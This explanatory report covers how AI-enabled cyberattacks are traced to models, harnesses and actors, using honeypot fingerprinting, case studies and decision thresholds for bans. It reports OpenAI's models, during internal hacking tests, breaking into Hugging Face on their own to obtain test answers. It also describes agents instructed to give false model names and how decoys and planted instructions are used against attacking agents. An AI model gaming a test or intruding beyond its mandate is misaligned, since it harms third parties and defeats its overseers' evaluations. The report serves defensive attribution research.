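Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and was preparing to sell shares to the public when it wrote the letter. The Next Web notes that the letter also asked for penalties against companies that distil without permission and supported restrictions on chip exports. These interests are a reason to want someone else to examine the logs, though they don't make the attribution wrong. A lawsuit could allow that, because each side might have to show the other its records. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that US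 companies had chosen to lobby instead, because neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

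## Can traces show which AI model or agent carried out an attack?

An organisation attacked by an AI agent normally has none of the AI provider's logs. It sees only the requests that reach its machines and any commands the agent runs there. It can try to work out from these traces which model chose the actions and which harness the model ran in. A harness is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, instructions and a control loop. Identifying the model and harness still doesn't reveal who ordered the attack.

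In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. The company thought the agent was built on a harness for security research, but it couldn't identify the model and didn't know whether it was hosted (run on a provider's servers) or open-weight (available for anyone to download).

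Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability internally, and they broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. According to OpenAI, the models chose this target themselves, so perhaps nobody ordered the attack, even though OpenAI was operating the models.

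The models' behaviour did not reveal OpenAI's role in the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

### Decoys that ask for a name

Attackers sometimes expose which model or agent they used. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used files that one attacker had left open by mistake to identify the model as DeepSeek and the harness as Hermes Agent. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, tried to get the same information from the target's side alone. The defender in their setup can't question the agent or read its conversation, but can choose what the agent finds.

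Some honeypots, decoy systems meant to attract attackers, make an attacking agent supply information to get what it wants. One imitates a server that uses MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools, and appears to hold keys for electricity substations. To open a session, the agent must state which model it runs on, in a field that looks like part of the protocol. It must then write short work records, such as a log entry and a risk assessment, before the server releases the keys.

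The model's name is declared evidence. It can reveal a model that the defender has never studied, but it may be false. The writing style of the records is behavioural evidence, which is harder to fake, but the defender needs samples from the same model for comparison.

Agents often gave several model names. Across three decoys, 32 percent of runs included at least one false name, often that of a retired model. On the MCP server, 13 of the 15 models tested claimed at some point to be the same old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the names of six retired models before its own. Pasquini and colleagues therefore listed the common false names and accepted the first valid name that was not on the list. This rule identified the right model in 89 percent of runs, compared with 76 percent when they took the first name given.

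The protocol field produced the true name in 14 of 15 runs. A more direct approach, planting instructions on a similar server that told agents to report their identity, produced no true names in 30 runs. The agents recognised the instructions as a prompt injection, and some concluded that the server was a trap.

### Recognising a model by its writing

If an agent gives no valid name, the method compares its writing with samples from known models, much as stylometry does for people. For each model, Pasquini and colleagues build a template by averaging the weighted n-gram counts of records from several attacks. They compute the same average for a new attack and pick the model whose template has the highest cosine similarity to it.

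The method subtracts the average of all the samples before comparing them, because every model is writing the same kind of record. In an invented example, two n-grams each appear 10 times per thousand on average. Model A uses them 12 and 9 times, model B uses them 9 and 12 times, and the unknown agent uses them 11 and 9 times. The agent's cosine similarity is 0.999 to A and 0.971 to B, which hardly separates the two models. Subtracting 10 from each count leaves (1, −1) for the agent, (2, −1) for A and (−1, 2) for B. The agent's similarity is then 0.95 to A and −0.95 to B.

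The table shows how often each kind of evidence identified the correct model out of 15. The second decoy imitates an internal desk that approves technical changes. The ranges include tests in which Pasquini and colleagues built the templates without samples from the harness or type of task being tested.

| Evidence | MCP server | Change desk |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name only | 88% | 90% |
| Writing only | 36 to 45% | 51 to 54% |
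| Declared name, or writing if there is no valid name | 90 to 91% | 92% |

Writing alone identified Grok 4.6 in 81 percent of runs and GLM-5.3 in only 21 percent. Guessing would be right about 7 percent of the time, so the writing is evidence of which model produced it. But the combined accuracy comes mostly from agents that gave their true names.

The results also provide little evidence about unknown models. The method always picks the nearest template, so it gives an unlisted model the name of whichever listed model it most resembles. Pasquini and colleagues tested it on unfamiliar harnesses and tasks, but never on a model without a template. They can add a new model from a few sample attacks, but only once they know it exists and can run it, so no outsider could have had a template for OpenAI's unreleased model.

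A small live deployment has already recorded an agent identified as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness. Neither the model nor the harness was in the experiments, so there was no template for them, and the model's name can only have come from the agent's own declaration. The paper reports no independent check of that declaration.

### Agents told to give a false name

Pasquini and colleagues also instructed six of the models to claim to be a different, real model. The agents gave the false name in 92 percent of runs, so the accuracy of declared names fell from 95 to 8 percent. The combined method did no better because it accepts any valid name. Accuracy based on writing alone fell only from 81 to 77 percent, but this test covered one task and six models, so the result probably overstates how well writing would identify all 15.

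The proposed remedy is to accept a declared name only if there is a template for that model, and otherwise to rely on the writing. This raised accuracy from 8 to 79 percent, but it worked because all three false names belonged to models without templates. It would still accept a false name that belongs to a model with a template. It would also reject truthful declarations from new models, such as the one apparently made by DeepSeek-V4.1.

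The agents had orders to hide their names but none to change how they wrote, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work against a more thorough disguise. Attackers may also learn to avoid the decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite tests in which Rouxii, an AI hacking agent, correctly identified open-source honeypots 97 percent of the time when its prompt included clues to look for, and 19 percent of the time when it didn't.

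### Recognising the harness

The harness has less influence on what an agent writes, but it handles data and time limits in ways that a target can detect. Some harnesses shorten passwords and keys in a tool's output before the model reads them. If the agent then tries to log in with a shortened key, the target can see which masking rule the harness used.

Another decoy leaks three credentials in different formats, so that every agent gets at least one that works.

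| Harness | Password in a web address | Two-part token | Three-part token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | Whole | Shortened | Shortened |
| OpenClaw | Shortened | Whole | Shortened |
| OpenCode | Whole | Whole | Whole |
| Claude Code | Whole | Whole | Whole |

OpenCode and Claude Code mask nothing, so the decoy needs other tests to tell them apart. It leaves one request unanswered for 150 seconds and records whether and when the harness stops waiting. It also checks whether several requests arrive together or one at a time.

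Pasquini and colleagues wrote their rules before the test, after reading the source code of about 20 harnesses. The rules identified the right harness in 92 percent of runs across the four harnesses in the table. In 44 percent of runs, the answer came from a strict rule and was always right. Most of the other correct answers relied on weaker signs that the model could have produced itself, for example by setting its own time limit. Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so that part of the test can't fully separate the effects of the harness from those of the model. The rules also depend on default settings, which a user or an update can change.

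### Other fingerprinting methods

Most methods with higher accuracy give the investigator more access or an easier task. LLMmap sends eight questions to an AI application and identifies the model from its answers, with over 95 percent accuracy across 42 model versions. *AgentTrace* (2026) has an agent copy ambiguous strings into a tool call and observes how it repairs the resulting errors. The target of an attack can't use either method because it can't give the attacking agent instructions.

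Trace, a closer comparison, identifies a hacking agent's model family from the commands it runs on a honeypot. It was right in 98 percent of sessions, but the test covered only seven families, with one model from each, in a single scenario. The test sessions also came from the same kind of runs as the training sessions, so the figure doesn't show that Trace is better than *Say Shibboleth*'s method.

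Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, identified 14 models from their clicks, scrolling and timing on websites. When every agent ran in the same harness, the F1 score (where 1 is perfect) averaged about 0.75 and reached 0.96 for the model that was easiest to identify. When they trained on one harness and tested on another, accuracy fell to near chance. Training on both brought F1 back to between 0.74 and 0.81.

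In *Say Shibboleth*, an unfamiliar harness reduced the accuracy of writing-based identification by at most four percentage points. The drop was probably small because the wording of a work record comes mostly from the model, whereas a harness affects how an agent clicks and how long it waits.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested whether they could tell when a model was not on their list. The AUC was above 0.6 for most models but ranged from 0.38, which is worse than guessing, to 0.84. Random delays between actions made known models harder to identify until the researchers retrained their program on sessions with such delays.

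Other researchers try to identify the agent software instead. *FP-Agent* (2026) found that typing, scrolling and mouse movement distinguished seven browsing agents even when their browser fingerprints were of little use. Kang and colleagues ran three open-source agents on the same model so that any differences would come from the software.

### The argument that attribution is impossible

Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024) argue in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* that no method can reliably identify the model behind a text in realistic settings, even with unlimited samples. They use Gold's 1967 framework, identification in the limit, and treat each model as a "language", the set of all texts it can produce. An investigator sees an endless sequence of texts from one model and, after each text, guesses which model produced it. The sequence includes every text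 the model can produce at least once, but an opponent can choose the order. For a method to succeed, its guesses must all be correct from some point on, whatever the order.

An investigator can identify the model or agent behind an attack from its traces if the list of candidates is finite and each can produce a different set of texts. The investigator rules out every candidate whose set lacks a text already seen, then chooses the remaining candidate with the narrowest set.

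Identifying the model from its outputs can be impossible if the list of candidates is infinite. Suppose one candidate can produce a row of x's of any length, and the others have maximum lengths of 1, 2, 3 and so on. However many rows the investigator has seen, they could have come from the unlimited model or from one whose maximum is the longest row so far. Cebrian and colleagues argue that fine-tuning, which adapts a model through further training, can produce an endless series of narrower versions like these.

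Their new theorem shows that identification can fail even with two candidates if both can produce the same texts with different probabilities. In their example, both models produce rows of x's of every length. Half of model 1's rows have an even length, compared with one-sixth of model 2's. But an opponent can present the rows in order of length (x, xx, xxx and so on) whichever model is the source. The two sequences are then identical, so no method can tell which model produced them.

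The theorem therefore assumes that the two models can produce exactly the same texts, and that the sequence of texts need not reflect how often each model produces them. The first assumption is reasonable, since large models can probably be prompted to write almost anything. The second fits an ordinary attack less well, because the agent's outputs are normally sampled from the model's own probabilities. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that such samples could reveal the difference between the models.

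In their example, random samples would quickly reveal which model produced them. A given even-length row is 3 times as probable under model 1 as under model 2, and a given odd-length row is 0.6 times as probable. Twenty independent rows, ten of even length and ten of odd length, would give a likelihood ratio of 3^10 × 0.6^10, or about 357, in favour of model 1.

The accuracy figures in *Say Shibboleth* are consistent with the theorem, which rules out a method that eventually succeeds on every possible sequence. A figure of 90 percent is an average over ordinary runs by 15 known models, and a method with that average can still fail whenever an opponent controls the evidence. In the false-name test, which came closer to the theorem's conditions, the declared names became almost useless.

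A more practical problem is that defenders can't keep templates for every version of the growing number of models. Using data up to January 2025 on 359 models and 112 datasets, Cebrian and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning each open model separately on each dataset would produce more than 30,000 versions. That number was doubling about every six months. Many of these versions may never have existed, and some would resemble their parent model closely enough to reveal its family.

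Computing power is less of an obstacle to tracing a single attack. By one optimistic estimate, comparing a text of 100,000 tokens with every known model would take 1.3 seconds on the Frontier supercomputer. But the investigator would need a copy of every model, and the developers of closed models don't release theirs.

### What a fingerprint is worth for finding a person

Many attackers may use the same model and harness, so a match between two attacks can be weak evidence that one actor carried out both. Suppose AI agents attack both the ferry company and a port, and an actor who attacks twice keeps the same set-up 90 percent of the time. If both attacks used a popular model in a public harness, and 30 percent of all such attacks use that combination, the match has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.3, or 3, which is less than 2 bits of evidence for a single actor. If both used a custom harness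 found in only one attack in 1,000, the ratio would be 0.9 / 0.001, or 900, which is almost 10 bits.

A custom harness could therefore help link campaigns after the actor changes accounts and addresses. Investigators might recognize it by a combination of time limits and masking rules that matches no known harness. But it would lose its value as evidence if its author sold or published it.

Whether the model was hosted may matter more for finding a person. The provider of a hosted model may have account, payment and address records that the target lacks. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no such records with a provider, but many people use open-weight models through hosting services, which may also keep logs. The name an agent declares can point to such a service. In one of the experiments, an agent running Mistral Medium 3.5 gave a name that began with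 "openrouter", a service that passes requests to many model providers.

If the provider agrees to help, the decoy can make the search easier. When an agent reads an invented site name or key on the decoy, its harness normally sends that text to the model. A provider that still has the prompts it received could search them for the invented string and find the account that sent it. That would be much stronger evidence than a similar writing style, though the account might still belong to a relay or to someone whose key the attacker had stolen.

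## How is a group of accounts tied to a named person, company or state?

To name the actor behind a group of accounts, an investigator has to match a trait in the logs to an outside record that already has a name attached, such as a domain registration, a staff page or another company's report on a hacking group. The match can point to the wrong actor if the trait doesn't belong to the actor or the outside record has the wrong name on it.

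| Evidence in the cluster | What it can match | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Server, address or domain | Infrastructure that researchers have tied to a known group | Groups rent, share and abandon machines |
| Alias or email address | Forum posts, code repositories, earlier attacks | Anyone can adopt an alias |
| Personal details in prompts | Staff pages, student records, job profiles | The user may lie or be describing someone else |
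| Targets | The known interests of a state or company | Many actors have the same interests |
| Working hours | Time zones and public holidays | Many countries share a time zone |
| Accounts with other companies | Subscriber and payment records obtained through a court | Sign-up details may be false, and some companies are beyond the court's reach |

### From accounts to a known hacking group

Security companies give hacking groups invented names and track them for years, often without knowing who the members are. An operator can therefore attribute accounts to a group before it can identify any person. OpenAI's *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts that used infrastructure related to two such groups, Vixen Panda (APT15) and Keyhole Panda (APT5). OpenAI linked the accounts to the groups itself but relied on others' earlier public attributions to link the groups to the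 Chinese state, so any error in those attributions carries over to OpenAI's conclusion.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the infrastructure was a server that only one group controls or a commercial proxy with many customers. The activity all came from the same networks but fell into separate subsets, including one for research and script editing and another for software development and system administration. The subsets could come from several teams or from unrelated customers of one supplier.

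OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a case study on phishing, describes a more specific link. The email address used to register one of the ChatGPT accounts had also reportedly sent phishing messages for a known group. The security company Volexity calls the group UTA0388, and Proofpoint tracks overlapping activity under another name. Senders can forge an email address, so the strength of this link depends on whether the messages came from the real mailbox. But some of the code the users worked on also resembled the group's malware. OpenAI went no further than saying that the users' language (Chinese) and targets (which included Taiwan's semiconductor industry) were consistent with work for Chinese intelligence.

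Some actors advertise what they have done. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a companion case study on malware development, describes users who posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals. The posts connect the accounts to a criminal community but don't identify anyone in it.

An outsider may also supply the name first. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner mercenary group. The project's researchers had confirmed the identities of the people involved without access to Anthropic's logs, so the two sets of evidence were largely independent. But analysts who start from such a tip expect a particular answer and may read ambiguous evidence as confirming it.

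### What users reveal about themselves

Iranian propagandists named their employers in conversation, which gave Anthropic an unusually direct lead. Anthropic still checked their claims against official branding in the documents they produced and against public sources about the people involved.

Investigators need to check users' claims about themselves because some are false. One user, who was designing a system to intercept torpedoes, claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector. Anthropic concluded that the user was associated with a Chinese manufacturer hoping to sell to China's navy, but couldn't determine which manufacturer. In another case, the developers of a drone swarm claimed to have funding from Russia's Ministry of Defence. Anthropic couldn't verify this and judged that they were probably freelancers. It linked nine accounts to them, eight of which contained only ordinary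 freelance work.

In a case it tracks as GTG-10007, Anthropic identified two of the attackers but not their sponsor, if they had one. The group's members wrote in Chinese and probably lived in Changsha. They targeted about 50 organisations and ran a round-the-clock search for unknown flaws in security products. Two were undergraduates studying computing at a university in Hunan province. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another. Anthropic doesn't publish their names or say how it identified them. The interview detail suggests at least one student also used Claude for personal matters.

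Anthropic calls this an espionage operation, and some of the material the group's software collected matched the Chinese state's intelligence priorities. But the members concentrated their hands-on intrusions on victims in China, which is harder to explain as foreign espionage. They could have been working for an agency or a contractor, or collecting flaws to sell or to impress employers. The student's job interview is not evidence that the prospective employer was involved.

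Anthropic links GTG-20006 to a state-backed group but doesn't identify any of its members. It says its attribution is "consistent with public reporting" that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. One member was a Russian speaker who used the handle "JackPoterz". The actor targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly ministries, embassies and defence companies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It also hijacked hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices, a method that Microsoft described in a July 2026 report.

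"Consistent with" is a weak claim, because the same evidence may fit other explanations just as well. Suppose 80 percent of Midnight Blizzard's operations have targets like these, but so do 40 percent of operations by Russia's other intelligence services. The targets would then favour Midnight Blizzard over those services by a likelihood ratio of only 2. They would be much better evidence that the actor was Russian, because few other countries' services would choose the same targets. Anthropic names the actor's malware and publishes other indicators, so companies that track Midnight Blizzard can compare them with their own records.

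### Names obtained through a lawsuit

Microsoft's case against Storm-2139 shows how a court can help. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unknown people over the use of stolen keys for its Azure OpenAI service. American courts let a plaintiff sue such defendants as "Does" and add their names later. Microsoft named four defendants two months later in its *Amended Complaint* (2025). They appeared to live in Iran, Hong Kong, Vietnam and the United Kingdom.

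| Claim | Source, according to Microsoft |
|---|---|
| Someone used customers' keys to make prohibited images | Microsoft discovered this in late July 2024 |
| The keys were stolen | Microsoft's investigation, which did not establish how the thieves got all of them |
| Four aliases belong to four named people | "Investigation and discovery" |
| Three other users appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark | Not stated |

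In the discovery stage of a lawsuit, one side can demand evidence from the other and subpoena it from outside companies. This matters here because Microsoft's own logs would mostly point to the victims whose keys were stolen and to a relay the defendants had built.

Microsoft lists aliases, websites and code repositories that a reader could check. For example, the defendant known as "Fiz" allegedly controlled a repository under the user name "notfiz", and "cg-dot" kept a version of the relay's software under that same alias. These details help connect an alias to the tools, but Microsoft has not published the evidence that connects the alias to a legal name, or said which record revealed which name.

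The relay recorded users' prompts before sending the results back. Those logs could show what each of its customers asked for, which Microsoft's logs might not. Microsoft asked the court to isolate and secure the relay's infrastructure, but the complaint doesn't say whether Microsoft obtained the logs.

The lawsuit also prompted people to come forward. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* reports that members of the group speculated online about who the unnamed defendants were. Some people wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others, and one email advised the lawyers to look for "drago", the alias of a man Microsoft later named. Such informants may know a lot, but they also have a reason to shift the blame, so investigators should treat their tips as leads until records confirm them.

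Even with a court's help, Microsoft could identify four of the network's users only by their aliases. It also withheld the names of two suspects in Illinois and Florida to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Its claims about the defendants it did name are allegations, which they could still contest in court.

### The dispute over GTG-1002

The most disputed attribution by an AI company dates from November 2025, when Anthropic announced that attackers had used Claude Code to attempt intrusions at about 30 organisations and had succeeded at a few. The announcement, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributed the attacks with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002.

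Anthropic's full report explains in 13 pages how the attack worked, but gives almost no evidence of who was responsible. The closest it comes is a remark that the attackers apparently handed their access to other teams, which suggests that an organisation was involved but doesn't indicate which country it was from.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups (*China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). This could be the strongest evidence, but its value depends on what overlapped, and Klein didn't say.

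Klein also said that the targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. According to Anthropic, the targets were technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, which would interest many other states too. A list of the actual victims might be more revealing than these broad categories.

Finally, the group mostly worked from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., took weekends off and appeared inactive on a Chinese holiday. CyberScoop doesn't give the time zone for these hours, and China shares its time zone with Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia. The holiday narrows the possibilities, but an unrelated group that took off one weekday in ten would have a 10 percent chance of matching it by coincidence. Klein said there was other evidence that he could not reveal.

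Many security researchers were unimpressed. Kevin Beaumont complained that the report had no indicators of compromise and that the attackers' techniques were all off-the-shelf. The Stack quoted another consultant who objected that the report lacked even an "attribution hint". The Stack also contrasted it with Volexity's report on UTA0388, published a month earlier, which did include indicators.

Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that without indicators such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, other organisations can't check whether the same campaign hit them. Indicators would also help to test the attribution, because a security company with its own records of Chinese groups could look for the overlap that Klein described. It still couldn't check the working hours, which are visible only in Anthropic's logs.

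Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies and research labs, and did not want to give them to the general public. Publishing evidence can show attackers which servers to abandon and which mistakes to avoid, but if a company withholds it, readers can't tell a strong case from a weak one. Independent confirmation from one of the companies that received the indicators would help, but CyberScoop's article doesn't mention any.

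Some critics doubted the attribution. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could build something private. She suggested they wanted to be caught, as a message to Washington. That is possible but hard to test, since almost any mistake could be deliberate. A simpler explanation is that Claude was good at the job. The objection is also weaker now, because Anthropic has since reported many more users in China who appeared to work for the state and chose Claude despite the risk.

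Anthropic's September 2026 report answers part of the criticism. It includes indicators for many new cases, such as attackers' addresses, domains and malware, but none for GTG-1002. It also calls the November case a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", which is more cautious than the original announcement. This may only be loose wording, as Anthropic doesn't say it has changed its mind.

| Case | Who was identified | Published evidence | What outsiders can check |
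|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 | Four named people | Aliases, websites, code repositories | The aliases and tools, but not the legal names |
| Keyhole and Vixen Panda | Two known groups | A statement that infrastructure was related | Almost nothing |
| UTA0388 | Overlap with a known group | A reused email address, similar malware | Volexity's indicators, but not OpenAI's logs |
| GTG-10007 | Two unnamed students | City, course, work history | Almost nothing |
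| GTG-20006 | A probable link to Midnight Blizzard | An alias, targets, malware, other indicators | The malware and infrastructure |
| GTG-1002 | A Chinese state-sponsored group | General descriptions in an interview | Almost nothing |

The table shows how open each company was, not whether its attributions were correct. OpenAI could have excellent evidence about the two Panda groups, and Microsoft could have matched an alias to the wrong person.

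### What "high confidence" means

Phrases such as "high confidence" come from intelligence agencies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees US intelligence agencies, sets the rules for analysts in a directive called *ICD 203*. The directive distinguishes likelihood from confidence.

Likelihood is the probability that something is true or will happen. The directive has a scale of seven terms, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 percent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 percent). "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent. Confidence describes how good the basis for a judgement is, including the quality and quantity of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the subject. To avoid confusion, the directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

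If one well-placed informant in the ferry case says that the foreign ministry paid the contractor, an analyst might judge that the ministry was probably involved, but have low confidence in that judgement because it depends on one person. An analyst can also be highly confident that the chance of something is even, as with a coin that has passed thousands of tests.

"High confidence" therefore has no fixed percentage, and it doesn't measure how often such judgements are right. AI companies don't have to follow the directive, and Anthropic's September report uses low, medium and high confidence without defining them.

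To measure its error rate, a company would have to make many attributions and later learn the true answers. A company with a real error rate of 14 percent in high-confidence cases would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting 20 out of 20 right, because 0.86^20 is about 0.05. By the same standard, it would need 59 correct answers in a row to rule out an error rate of 5 percent. Companies rarely learn the truth in even a few cases, and those cases are unlikely to be typical, since careless actors are more likely to confess or end up in court.

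Confidence levels are more useful when a company gives one for each step of an attribution. Anthropic did this for an operation in China that monitored dissidents. It had high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that the actor was a contractor working for the government. In another case, involving the surveillance of Uyghurs in Syria, it had low confidence that the actor was a contractor rather than part of China's security services.

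In the GTG-1002 announcement, by contrast, Anthropic gives one confidence level for several claims. It could be nearly certain that one group ran the campaign, fairly sure that the group was Chinese, and less sure that the state sponsored it. "State-sponsored" is also vague, since a sponsor might give orders, pay for results or only tolerate the activity.

### Planted evidence

Planted evidence can lead even a careful analyst to the wrong answer. The best-known example is Olympic Destroyer, malware that disrupted computer systems at the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Within days, researchers had found features that pointed variously to China, Russia and North Korea, according to *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia.

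The strongest clue was the Rich header, a block of data that Microsoft's programming tools add to a Windows program. It records which tools and versions produced the program, so it can serve as a fingerprint of the programmer's set-up. Security Affairs reports that the security company Kaspersky ran the malware through a code-comparison system. The header perfectly matched the one in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group, and nothing else in the collection.

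Kaspersky staff at an affected site in South Korea found that the attackers' methods and apparent motive were unlike those of Lazarus. Researchers then checked the header by hand and found that it didn't match the code in the rest of the file. They concluded on Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, that someone had deliberately copied the header from Lazarus malware. The 2020 US indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya also covered this attack.

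A likelihood ratio shows why the perfect match was misleading. Suppose a header like this appears in 90 percent of Lazarus attacks and, by chance, in one in 10,000 attacks by others. The ratio is then 9,000, which looks conclusive. But if others copy the header to frame Lazarus in 2 percent of their attacks, it appears in about 2.01 percent of them, and the ratio falls to about 45. At that rate of forgery, the ratio can't exceed 0.9 / 0.02, or 45, however rarely the header appears by chance.

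Publishing a trait used to identify an attacker also raises the risk of forgery, since other attackers have to know about the trait to copy it. Publication helps others check the attribution, but it makes the same evidence less reliable in future cases.

Much of the evidence in an AI operator's logs would be easier to plant than a Rich header. An actor could write prompts in Russian, work Moscow hours, mention a Russian ministry or leave a Russian user name in a file path. A model can also help the actor imitate someone else's writing style. It is harder to control a server that a known group has used for years, or to keep every detail of a false identity consistent through months of work.

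Investigators should test an attribution against evidence that the actor had no reason to expect anyone to examine. If the name "D. Voss" appears only in one conspicuous error message, someone may have planted it. A set-up is less likely if the name also appears in the metadata of files from several months, some of which predate the attack. This test can't rule out a patient forger who anticipated it.

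Vitaly Kamluk, a Kaspersky researcher, told reporters that attribution was "getting impossible" because of such forgeries, according to The Japan Times (2018). Yet Kaspersky exposed this forgery about a month after the attack. The case is better evidence that a single perfect match can mislead than that attribution is hopeless, although nobody knows how many better forgeries have gone unnoticed.

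### Whether sophistication still points to a state

Anthropic's claim that sophistication no longer shows who is behind an attack is plausible, because AI gives lone attackers abilities that once required a skilled team. Suppose 80 percent of state operations once looked sophisticated, compared with 5 percent of others. Sophistication would then have a likelihood ratio of 16 in favour of a state. If AI raised the second figure to 60 percent, the ratio would fall to 1.3, and sophistication would be only weak evidence of a state. The French-speaking hacktivist Anthropic reported shows that one person can now run a large campaign, but a handful of notable cases can't show how common this is. Anthropic hasn't published the count that would, which is the number of sophisticated operations among all the attackers it catches.

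Anthropic doesn't always follow its own advice. In the same report, it judged that a user in China who gathered information on American microwave weapons had "state-grade tradecraft", based on the breadth and sophistication of the research. The user searched more than a dozen databases, applied formal methods of analysis and produced appendices of about 45 pages, but a capable model can help anyone do all of this. The user's stated audience, senior Communist Party, military or security officials, is better evidence of a state connection, though the user could have invented it.

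Anthropic describes GTG-1002 as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, but adds that the attackers relied mostly on open-source tools and that groups with less experience and money could now carry out similar attacks. The scale of the attack is therefore weak evidence of a state sponsor.

A lack of sophistication doesn't rule out a state actor. OpenAI described the users who overlapped with UTA0388 as competent but unsophisticated. They discussed encryption in detail with the model, but then protected their malware's traffic with a single fixed key.

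An actor's access may now be a better clue than its skill, because a model can write software but can't grant permission to use a government system. Anthropic linked one user to a Chinese municipal cyber police unit, and this user's software queried a government surveillance database. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a system for intercepting communications on all three of the country's mobile networks. Such a system would be hard to run for long without official cooperation.

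A user who has access to government records may also have stolen them. GTG-20006 took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, and an analyst who saw only the records might have mistaken the thief for an official. Signs of routine, authorised work are stronger evidence that a user is an official. The user linked to the cyber police also had the software send daily reports to supervisors, which a thief would have no reason to do.

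## How sure must an operator be before it acts?

An operator is rarely certain that it has linked the right accounts or identified the right actor. How much doubt it should accept depends on what it plans to do, because reading a few more of an innocent user's requests does much less harm than publicly accusing that user of spying.

### A threshold for each response

Let p be the probability that the operator's judgement about an actor is right. Let C be the cost of acting if the judgement is wrong, and M the cost of failing to act if it is right. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is therefore the better choice when

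p > C / (C + M)

Suppose the operator in the ferry case is considering naming the foreign ministry. If a false accusation would do 20 times as much harm as wrongly staying silent, the operator should be at least 20/21, or about 95 percent, sure before naming it. If the operator is only deciding whether to block a request, and a mistaken block would do as much harm as a missed attack, the threshold is 50 percent.

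The table applies the rule to seven responses, in rough order of the harm a mistake would do. The ratios are invented.

| Response | Harm if the operator is wrong | C / M | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Staff read private conversations | 0.1 | 9% |
| Identity check | Delay, and a document handed over | 0.25 | 20% |
| Blocking a request | A task fails | 1 | 50% |
| Banning an account | One user loses access, and perhaps work | 4 | 80% |
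| Banning a cluster | A whole firm or many strangers lose access | 10 | 91% |
| Sharing data with other companies or the police | Bans elsewhere, or an investigation | 15 | 94% |
| Naming an actor in public | Lasting damage to a reputation, or sanctions | 20 | 95% |

Two of the ferry accounts had only about a 28 percent chance of being run by the same actor, once the operator allowed for how rare such pairs are. By these figures, that chance would justify closer monitoring or an identity check, but not a ban.

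The thresholds are lower for more damaging attacks. If the suspected attack would do five times as much damage, the threshold for banning an account falls from 80 to 44 percent. M should include only the harm that the response would prevent. If the actor would soon be back with a new account, a ban might prevent only a tenth of the harm, and the threshold would rise from 80 to 98 percent.

The rule compares acting with doing nothing, but an operator can often take a milder action. Replacing the veterinary clinic's copied key would probably lock out the thief with almost no disruption to the clinic, so the operator would have no reason to ban the account.

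Most of C falls on the user. If a ban is mistaken, the operator may lose a $20 subscription and the user may lose a week's work, so an operator that counts only its own losses will ban people too readily.

### How often bans are mistaken

AI companies' main public figures don't include an error rate for bans. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for government requests and child-safety reports, but not for bans or appeals. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) give figures for bans and appeals in the first half of each year.

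| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In the six months between these periods, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts. The totals include bans for any reason, such as signing up from an unsupported location, so they don't show how many people Anthropic banned because it had linked them to somebody else.

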